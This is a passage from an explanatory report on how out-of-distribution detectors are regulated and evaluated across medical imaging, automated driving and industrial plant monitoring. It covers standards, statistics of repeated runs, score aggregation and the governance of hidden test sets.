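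Harmonised standards are meant to supply the missing detail. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on several topics, including accuracy and robustness. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and listed it in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The first standard to be ready was EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard for all sectors, and according to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. It governs how a company organises its work, so compliance does not show a hospital how well a model performs on images from a new scanner.

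The accuracy and robustness standard, prEN 18229-2, is further behind. Comments on the draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), a page from Serbia's standards institute. According to its scope, the draft will provide "high-level horizontal requirements", which suggests general rules rather than tests for particular fields. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, still listed the draft as under development, along with another on evaluating computer vision.

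To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation goes well. They then leave any comments from the consultation for the next version, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. If an expert asks for a more specific robustness test, the first edition may therefore not include it.

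### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, pays more attention to changes in data, such as those caused by a new hospital scanner. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends testing on data independent of the training data, for example from other clinical sites, and reporting results for subgroups as well as overall. It also recommends a plan for monitoring performance after release, since patients, equipment and clinical practice change.

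The FDA is mainly concerned with whether the device still works at another site, which is closer to what Camelyon17 tests than to what OpenMIBOOD tests. A detector that flags unfamiliar scans could help control the risk, but the draft does not prescribe a test for such a detector.

A second guidance document, finalised in December 2024, covers planned changes. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. For example, a company that expects hospitals to buy a new scanner could specify how many scans from that scanner it will collect and what sensitivity the retrained model must reach. The company then cannot lower the threshold after seeing the results. But the threshold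 applies to only one device, so it does not help to compare products.

The FDA does not seem to have settled how to measure performance after release. In September 2025 it asked the public for practical ways to do so, including ways to detect a gradual decline.

### Road vehicles and the operational design domain

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a car whose camera and software work as designed may still hit a crate because its perception model never learned to recognise one. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. Under ISO 21448, developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. They choose their own acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate, and work out how much testing it requires.

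Obstacle benchmarks are only indirect evidence about unknown hazards. Developers who test on SegmentMeIfYouCan already know about the objects in it, even if the model may not have seen them before. A good score shows that the model can detect some objects it did not train on, but the standard also requires developers to look for situations that nobody has put in a test set.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including how to specify and check their datasets. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The standard lists many topics the argument must address but, by design, sets no pass mark.

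Safety claims for automated vehicles depend on the operational design domain, the conditions a system is built for, such as dry motorways in daylight. The design domain can differ from the training data, as Hodge and colleagues show with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the design domain, so engineers could keep the car out of places with Chinese signs. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training set may contain too few examples, so engineers could collect more pictures. The model may also fail to learn a sign that the data cover well, in which case engineers could change the training.

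### Failure limits in industry

IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels for electronic safety equipment. For a function that a plant rarely needs, such as an emergency shutdown, the average probability that it fails when needed must be below 1 in 10 at level 1, 1 in 100 at level 2, 1 in 1,000 at level 3 and 1 in 10,000 at level 4.

It is tempting to apply these limits to fault detectors. If a shutdown depended entirely on a detector that misses 5% of dangerous faults, it could reach only level 1, even if every other part were perfect. Demonstrating a higher level would take more faults than most datasets contain. If a detector catches all $n$ independent, representative faults in a test, the upper limit on its miss rate, with 95% confidence, is

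$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The batch distillation data contain 71 confirmed faults, so even a perfect result would show only that the miss rate is below about 4%. Level 2 would require about 300 faults without a miss.

However, the numerical limits mainly address random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks. A neural network's errors are systematic, because the same input produces the same mistake every time. For systematic failures, the standard relies on careful development methods. For software at levels 2 to 4, it recommends against using AI to correct faults.

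The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have since tried to accommodate AI. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses using AI in safety functions and using conventional safety functions to supervise AI. A more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. The ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural network robustness is already available, but it describes assessment methods and sets no required score.

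Some industrial AI may fall outside the EU's high-risk rules. Under the 2026 amendment, a system intended only to improve performance, or only for quality control unrelated to safety, does not fulfil a safety function. A camera that grades almonds by appearance would probably not fulfil one, but a camera that a food company relies on to remove broken glass might.

### Where detection enters a safety argument

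Hodge and colleagues, at the University of York, reviewed how OOD detection can support a safety case. It can contribute at four stages:

- *Specification.* Engineers define the design domain and set a measurable requirement for the detector, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate. (They also have to state which group is positive.)
- *Data collection.* Detection methods can reveal parts of the design domain that the data do not cover, and unsuitable examples that have found their way into the training set.
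- *Training and verification.* Testers who are independent of the developers look for conditions in which the model does badly. The detector's accuracy can be one of the criteria for release.
- *Operation.* The detector watches for single unfamiliar inputs and for slow changes. An alarm may call a person, start a fallback or lead to retraining. If the operating conditions have changed for good, engineers must also revise the safety case.

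Most of the benchmarks covered so far produce evidence for the third stage. They rarely test what happens after an alarm.

Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "in-distribution" as a synonym for "safe". A system that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious harm in the other 1%. Conversely, an unfamiliar input can be harmless, as in their example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling may make its model very uncertain, although the colour is irrelevant to the task.

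They also argue that in safety-critical use, missing few OOD inputs matters more than a high AUROC, as long as false alarms stay manageable. Very few of the papers they reviewed report running times, and even fewer report the worst-case time, which matters for a car that has to brake in time. They call for a standard for metrics, and for shared datasets and baselines in fields other than image analysis.

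### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues tested monitors for all three of their categories on the same task, finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained a small object detector on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways.

The design-domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and angle with a permitted approach path. The OOD monitor checks whether an image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges are within the usual range for the training images. The model-scope monitor compares the network's outputs with those it produced for correct detections in training. The first two columns of figures below are shares of all test images. The last column is a new calculation from the published results:

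| Monitors | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers refused | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Design domain | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Design domain and model scope | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors catch 48% of the errors, but they also reject 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% of images at random would catch about 41% of the errors. The error rate among accepted images falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Dario and colleagues take the combined result as evidence that the monitors complement one another, but adding the OOD monitor to the other two makes the system reject more images without making its answers on the accepted images more reliable.

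The comparison is somewhat unfair to the design-domain monitor, because refusing an image from outside the permitted approach path counts against it whenever the model happens to find the runway. The OOD monitor is also deliberately simple, so a more sophisticated one might perform better. Dario and colleagues conclude that the system refuses too many images for safety-critical use.

A second experiment added fog, blur, noise and excess brightness. The written design domain excludes fog, but the design-domain monitor could not detect it because the dataset contains no weather information, so the OOD monitor had to. It rejected 95% of images in the thickest fog, although the model was still right on 71% of those images. With medium frosted-glass blur, the OOD monitor caught only about 16% of the errors. The model-scope monitor did worst on the strongest noise, where it caught 6% of the errors,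 while the OOD monitor caught them all by rejecting every image.

### Should the rules prescribe common tests?

Those who favour process-based rules point out that missing a runway, a tumour or a leak has different consequences, as do false alarms in each case, so no single threshold could suit all three. A fixed public test can also become a training target, and it covers only the hazards its designers thought of. EU legislators used similar reasoning in 2026 when they dropped a mandatory template for post-release monitoring plans, partly so that providers could adapt their plans to their own organisation. The Commission must still publish a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

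The drawback is that two products can satisfy the same rule with evidence that nobody can compare. If one company declares its brain-scan classifier's accuracy on familiar scanners and another declares accuracy on new ones, the second product could look worse only because its test was harder. The landing study could compare three very different monitors because it scored them on the same images with the same measures.

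Car safety already combines both approaches. Regulators prescribe the barrier and speed for crash tests, and manufacturers must also manage risks that no crash test covers. The analogy is imperfect because developers can train a model on a published test set. A common AI test would therefore need data that developers cannot see, as in the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge.

A common test protocol could define the metrics and let each sector set its own limits. Hazards differ between fields, which is a good reason not to impose one threshold on all of them, but a much weaker reason to let each company define its own metrics. A hospital and a carmaker can tolerate different false-alarm rates and still calculate them the same way.

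## What would a standard evaluation across domains have to specify?

A hospital, a carmaker and a chemical plant could test their detectors by the same rules without sharing data. The rules would have to specify what a detector is for, how each test input differs from the training data, which models the detectors run on, what data developers may use for tuning, how many false alarms are acceptable, and how to report robustness. BRAVO and ControlledShifts specify some of these for driving, but no benchmark yet covers medical imaging, driving and plant monitoring together.

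### What to fix before the test

A standard evaluation would have to specify what a detector should flag. OpenMIBOOD scores a detector on how well it flags unfamiliar images, while Jaeger and colleagues want it to flag the classifier's errors. Even perfect detection of unfamiliar images would not guarantee that a detector catches those errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) simulated a detector that flagged every OOD input and nothing else, using 27 OOD datasets and two networks. In most cases it missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all on familiar inputs.

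One test run can score both OOD detection and error detection if the results file records whether each input was OOD and whether the model got it wrong, so a standard doesn't have to choose between them. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for this joint evaluation. Developers would still have to declare beforehand which score counts, because otherwise they could report only the better one.

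*Shift labels.* "Near" and "far" mean different things in different benchmarks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier assign these labels by measurement instead of judgement. They use CLIP features to compute four distances between each OOD dataset and the ID data, then cluster the datasets into near, mid and far. A dataset of house numbers is mid when the ID data is CIFAR-10 and far when it is Tiny ImageNet. Three versions of CLIP largely agreed on the order of the datasets, although the distance that relies on class names was unstable. The method is an improvement for photographs, but CLIP can't process pressure sensor readings, and a single distance can't distinguish a new disease from a new scanner.

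Labels should therefore record attributes such as disease, scanner, scan settings and hospital separately. A tester could then select cases of unfamiliar diseases on familiar scanners, where the best medical detector did worst. Navarro and colleagues already define each driving shift by a named property. Blakely went further and described disturbances by the role each instrument plays, such as a flow that oscillates and a pressure that should respond. He then matched these roles to instruments on the simulator and the sodium loop, and reported a disturbance as missing where no instrument fitted.

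Swapping one set of ResNet-50 weights for another changed whether detector rankings on ImageNet agreed with those on medical data. A standard should publish the exact weights of its base models and test every detector on at least two architectures. Requiring those weights would exclude methods that retrain the network, so those methods would need a separate track with a fixed list of permitted training data, as in BRAVO.

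It may also be possible to choose a detector for each model. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a predictor that shortlists detectors using measurements of how a classifier's training features cluster, without any OOD data for that classifier. When they trained it on one convolutional architecture and tested it on another, the gap to the best available detector was 55–80% smaller than with the strongest single detector used everywhere. However, they scored each shortlist by its best detector, and a user would not know which one that was.

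*Tuning data.* Krumpl and colleagues showed that the all-layer Mahalanobis detector's weights depend on the choice of OOD examples. A standard evaluation should therefore list results separately for detectors tuned on no OOD data, on OOD data from other sources than the test, and on OOD data from the same sources as the test. For small photographs, Zhang and colleagues use different classes for tuning and testing, but cross-validation results suggest that separating classes is not always enough.

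*Operating point.* Developers should choose the false-alarm limit before they have any results, as Blakely did. A standard should state the limit in alarms per hour or day, because the same false-alarm rate can produce very different numbers of alarms. Blakely's recurrent network produces about one score for every 20 from detectors that score each reading, so at the same rate it raises far fewer false alarms. The standard should also require developers to publish the rate they actually got, because a detector may not be able to get close to the limit. One detector produced only about 11 different scores for some 11,500 normal readings, which left almost no choice of threshold.

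A standard evaluation of robustness should report accuracy on shifted inputs together with detection of unfamiliar ones. The two scores were almost uncorrelated in BRAVO, so neither can replace the other.

The file format can affect a score. Vu and colleagues required confidence values as 16-bit images, which allow 65,536 levels. PixOOD's useful scores were mostly in the lowest 5% of that range, or about 3,300 levels, so its developers stretched that part over 80% of the range before submitting. Without this step, rounding would have removed detail, so scores should be stored as 64-bit numbers.

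### How many runs, and how many test sets?

The number of training runs a standard should require depends on the claim being tested. A hospital buying a finished model needs to know how that model performs, but a researcher who claims that a method is better has to train several models with it, because models trained the same way may behave differently.

Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimate the uncertainty in the average scores of models that are already trained. They draw test examples at random with replacement, recompute each model's average over all tasks, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of these averages form a confidence interval. They acknowledge that the interval leaves out variation from training.

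For claims about methods, five runs are too few for one common test. In a Wilcoxon test on five paired differences, the strongest possible evidence is that all five point the same way. If the methods were equally good, the probability of that would be

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

so the p-value can never fall below 0.05. With six runs the minimum is 0.031. Blakely, who used five, adds that five runs can show that a detector is unstable but not that it is stable.

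A standard evaluation should vary the split between training and test images and the epoch at which training stops, as well as the random seed. When Szyc and colleagues redrew the split, every detector's AUROC for CIFAR-100 against house numbers varied by more than ten points. Stopping training at a different epoch could also change the detectors' ranking. For a different family of models, *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) found that single runs were especially misleading at particular training-set sizes, so a method that looks stable on one dataset may not be stable on a smaller one.

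Extra runs do nothing about a shortage of test sets. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma_{run}$ and between OOD datasets with $\sigma_{set}$, the standard error of the average over $R$ runs and $D$ datasets is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{run}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{set}^2}{D}}$$

In a hypothetical example, scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between runs and 10 points between datasets. Five runs on four datasets then give a standard error of 5.2 points. Increasing the number of runs to 50 reduces it only to 5.0, while keeping five runs and using 16 datasets reduces it to 2.8.

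*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) reports a case from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. With 64 test maps, no number of training runs would have been enough to estimate one agent's success rate to within five percentage points.

Confidence intervals have to reflect this structure. According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), intervals that resample only individual attempts are far too narrow, and one should resample at every level. For brain scans, that means drawing hospitals first and then patients within them, never single slices. OpenMIBOOD's brain benchmark has only three near-OOD datasets, and drawing three with replacement gives ten different combinations, so it would be more honest to report the three scores than an interval.

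Comparisons should be paired, with both detectors scoring the same inputs on the same trained models. If two detectors' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their difference is about 71% of what it would be if the scores were independent. The detectors' individual confidence intervals can overlap even when the paired difference is clearly distinguishable from zero.

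For time series, a standard evaluation would also have to compare abnormal scores only with normal scores from the same time step. When *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) did this, one detector's AUROC fell from a high overall value to 53.9, because the detector had mostly been separating early readings from late ones.

### DCV-ROOD: cross-validation with two kinds of fold

Cross-validation gets more out of limited data by splitting them into parts, called folds, and testing on each fold in turn. Applied naively to OOD detection, it could put the "unfamiliar" classes into the training data. Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, avoid this by splitting the two kinds of data differently. With five folds, the procedure is:

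1. Split the ID data into five folds, each with the same mix of classes.
2. Split the OOD classes into five groups, keeping all images of a class together.
3. Train on four ID folds. Methods that use outlier exposure also train on four of the OOD groups.
4. Test on the remaining ID fold and OOD group.
5. Repeat until every fold and group has served as test data, and compare the detectors over the five rounds.

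When a class has subtypes, every ID fold should contain all of them. Otherwise, a classifier that has learned "dog" from spaniels and Labradors may flag a Shih Tzu as OOD. The OOD groups should include close relatives of the known classes, because telling dogs from birds is too easy. The same would apply to tumour subtypes.

To check the procedure, Urrea-Castaño and colleagues compared eight detectors on small general images. They first built a reference from 100 random splits, in which 19 of the 28 pairs of detectors differed significantly in their detection rate at 5% false alarms. They then ran the cross-validation ten times. The 19 differences each appeared in 9.8 of these runs on average. The other nine pairs showed a difference in two runs on average, though one of them did in nine. That pair had only just missed significance in the reference (p = 0.059), so the difference may be real.

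Their reference results also reveal a weakness. These are the energy score's detection rates at 5% false alarms:

| ID and OOD data | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | 33% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits | 16% | 97% |
| Two sets of classes from CIFAR-100 | 34% | 36% |

The training outliers never shared a class with the test outliers, but both came from the same dataset. Outlier exposure helped a lot when the OOD images came from another dataset, and hardly at all when all the images came from CIFAR-100. The network most likely learned to recognise the other dataset's images by their general appearance.

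A medical version should therefore hold out whole hospitals as well as whole diseases. A plant version would need to hold out blocks of time, since random folds would put readings from neighbouring minutes into both training and test data. Nobody appears to have tried either version. Testers should also record the choice of OOD classes separately from the training seed. In *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), each seed selected different OOD classes, and the scores varied noticeably as a result.

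### What a single total hides

The next table takes four detectors from the three-domain comparison. The last two columns are new calculations from the AUROCs on its ten tasks, with 1 as the best rank:

| Detector | Natural | Medical | Industrial | Mean | Worst task | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.2 | 84.1 | 96.1 | 89.1 | 71.7 | 2.1 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 74.8 | 98.4 | 93.8 | 89.0 | 54.4 | 2.6 |
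| ViM | 85.2 | 81.0 | 94.5 | 86.9 | 64.5 | 3.1 |
| GRAM | 87.5 | 75.1 | 97.6 | 86.7 | 36.5 | 2.2 |

The all-layer Mahalanobis detector has about the same mean score as Mahalanobis++, although it performs close to chance on ImageNet. GRAM is last by mean score and by worst-task score but second by average rank, which doesn't reflect how far a detector trails the others. GRAM would rank last of four on surgery whether its AUROC there was 36 or 63.

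Average rank also depends on which other detectors are in the table, so adding one can change the order of two others whose scores stay the same. Suppose somebody adds the energy score, which has a mean of only 64. It beats Mahalanobis++ on two tasks and GRAM on none, so Mahalanobis++ drops to an average rank of 2.3 and GRAM, still at 2.2, takes the lead.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found similar reversals on 44 of the 57 subjects in a benchmark for language models. Majority voting, in which one model beats another if more metrics favour it, can also produce circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They found such circles on 51 of the 57 subjects. They also prove that circles cannot occur when all the models can be put in a single order so that each metric's preference rises to one peak and falls away on both sides. This condition held for every subject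 in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried, so a benchmark's organisers should check whether it holds before relying on a vote.

Any rule for combining scores into a total reflects a preference about which results matter most. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers eight rank-based rules and lets users choose among them. Judging each detector by its worst score makes sense for someone who needs one detector to work everywhere, but a single mislabelled test set could decide the result, and few buyers need one detector for domains as different as keyhole surgery and wheat.

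A profile, meaning the full row of scores without a total, is the better default. It can still rule out a detector such as ViM, which Mahalanobis++ beats in all three domains, but it will often not identify a single best detector.

Profiles are also useful within a domain. One of Blakely's detectors looks for sudden changes between readings. It had a perfect AUROC on four disturbances but scored exactly 50 on the sodium loop when an attacker shifted readings by a constant amount, because the differences between consecutive readings stayed the same. An average over all disturbances would not have revealed this failure, but an operator who saw the profile could add a detector that compares levels.

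### A specimen protocol

The protocol below applies these rules to three systems. The numbers are illustrative, and the people responsible for each system would have to set their own.

| Field | Brain-scan classifier | Road-obstacle detector | Plant monitor | Common? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Refuse scans outside its intended use | Find anything the car must avoid | Warn of faults, ignore planned changes | No |
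| Unit of scoring | Patient | Obstacle | Fault, from start to end | No |
| Alarm budget | 1 in 20 familiar patients | 1 false alert per 10 hours of driving | 3 false alarms a day | No |
| Time allowed | 5 minutes | 0.1 seconds per image | 2 minutes from first visible effect | No |
| Shift attributes | Disease, scanner, settings, hospital | Object, weather, light, place | Fault, operating mode, sensor condition | Layout only |
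| Control data | Known diagnoses from the new scanner | The same roads without obstacles | Matching fault-free runs | Rule only |
| Base model | Two published classifiers | Two published segmentation networks | None, but a fixed training period | Rule only |
| OOD data for tuning | None | Pasted objects, in a separate list | None | Rule only |
| Detection result | Unfamiliar patients flagged | Obstacles found | Faults found, and median delay | Reporting |
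| Robustness result | Accuracy on new scanners | Labelling accuracy in rain and at night | False alarms in new planned modes | Reporting |
| Statistics | At least 6 runs; resample hospitals, then patients | At least 6 runs; resample drives, then images | At least 6 runs; resample plant runs, then faults | Yes |
| Results file | Identifier, score, flag, model output, time | The same | The same | Yes |

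A standard evaluation can use the same file format, reporting and statistics in every domain, because these don't depend on the consequences of an error. The number of alarms allowed, the unit of scoring and the time limit do depend on them, so they have to be set for each domain. For example, a detector can take five minutes to check a scan that waits an hour for a radiologist, but that is far too long to detect a crate in front of a moving car.

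The false-alarm budget also determines how much ordinary data the test needs. To show with 95% confidence that a car raises fewer than one false alert in ten hours, testers would need at least 30 hours of obstacle-free driving with no alerts. A thousand familiar patients would produce about 50 false alarms at the brain-scan budget, give or take seven, which is precise enough for most purposes.

The plant column is the hardest to fill. A monitor can ignore planned changes only if the test data record when operators made them, and few public datasets cover several operating modes. To fill the brain-scan column, somebody would have to collect stroke and normal scans from the same scanners.

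### Private data and hidden test sets

Hospitals often cannot release scans, and BASF withheld details of its process even when it published data. The usual solution is to send the software to whoever holds the data, as in the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge. MedPerf, an open platform from the industry consortium MLCommons, lets several hospitals test a model on their own patients' data and return only the scores. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested companies' face recognition software on unreleased images for years, so the approach also works for commercial products.

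Hiding the test data makes labelling errors harder to find. Outsiders found the familiar objects in ImageNet's OOD test sets because they could look at the images. An independent auditor would therefore have to check the labels, and the organisers should release a small sample so that developers know what to expect.

Scores can also leak information about the hidden data. If 100 equally good detectors each have an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring one will appear about 2.5 points better than average, which is as large as the biggest lead that Szyc and colleagues found in the 2022 OpenOOD results. BRAVO attracted nearly 100 submissions. It allowed each team one account and required entrants to describe their method and make their model and the code for running it accessible. A stricter server could show scores on half of the test data during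 the competition and rank entries on the other half.

### Licences, ageing and upkeep

Licences are also an obstacle. Cityscapes and MVTec AD are free for research but not for commercial use, so a company may be unable to use them to test a product. Organisers would need to obtain permission for commercial testing, or let companies run the protocol on data they have licensed themselves.

Test sets also become less useful over time, as scores approach the maximum, developers learn the quirks of the data, and newer models may have trained on the images. One remedy is to replace perhaps a quarter of the data each year and run a few old detectors on both versions, so that readers can tell whether scores rose because detectors improved or because the test got easier. Each release needs a version number, because scores from different versions may not be comparable, as with OpenOOD's near-OOD results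 on ImageNet. Blakely's software stores a fingerprint of the input data with every result, so readers can easily spot a score from an outdated dataset.

All this requires someone to pay for servers and staff long after the first paper. University groups lose their students and grants. Companies have money but also products to sell. valeo.ai, which organised BRAVO, belongs to a car-parts supplier, and one of the groups behind ICONIC-444 and PRISM is a company that provided much of the infrastructure. That does not make their benchmarks unfair, but if a standard evaluation's results affect sales, no company selling those products should run it.

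The most workable arrangement is probably for a public metrology institute to maintain the definitions and scoring code, while separate groups of radiologists, road-safety engineers and plant operators control the data and budgets. The EU's AI Act already tells the Commission to work with such institutes to encourage benchmarks, but does not say who should run them. Fees could cover the cost of running the tests, but universities would need an exemption or they would stop checking the companies' claims.

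### One benchmark or one protocol?

A single benchmark would encourage overfitting and would be poor at finding problems specific to one field. An expert on street scenes is unlikely to think of testing for a stent in a blood vessel or a valve that sticks only when the plant starts up.

A common protocol does not require common data, which almost completely answers the second objection. Each field can add its own hazards as new attributes, while the rules for thresholds, repeated runs and reporting stay the same. Blakely's study is a small example, in which a separate adapter converts each plant's readings into one format and the same code then creates the disturbances, runs the detectors and scores them. Krumpl and colleagues did something similar for photographs, medical images and industrial images.

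The reply is weaker against overfitting. Developers can tune to a metric as well as to a dataset, and a shared mistake such as point adjustment would spread to every field. Keeping the raw scores of every entry would help, because others could recompute the results under a different rule. Reporting results separately for each kind of unfamiliar input would also help. *In or Out?* (2023) recommends reporting errors for each of NINCO's 64 OOD classes, because it is much harder to improve results on most of them by overfitting than to improve the mean.

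A common protocol also would not make scores comparable between fields. A detector that catches 90% of strokes is not necessarily as good as one that catches 90% of crates, because one test may be harder. The more modest benefit is that an engineer who moves from cars to hospitals would know what "90% detected" means, and a regulator could check how somebody arrived at it.
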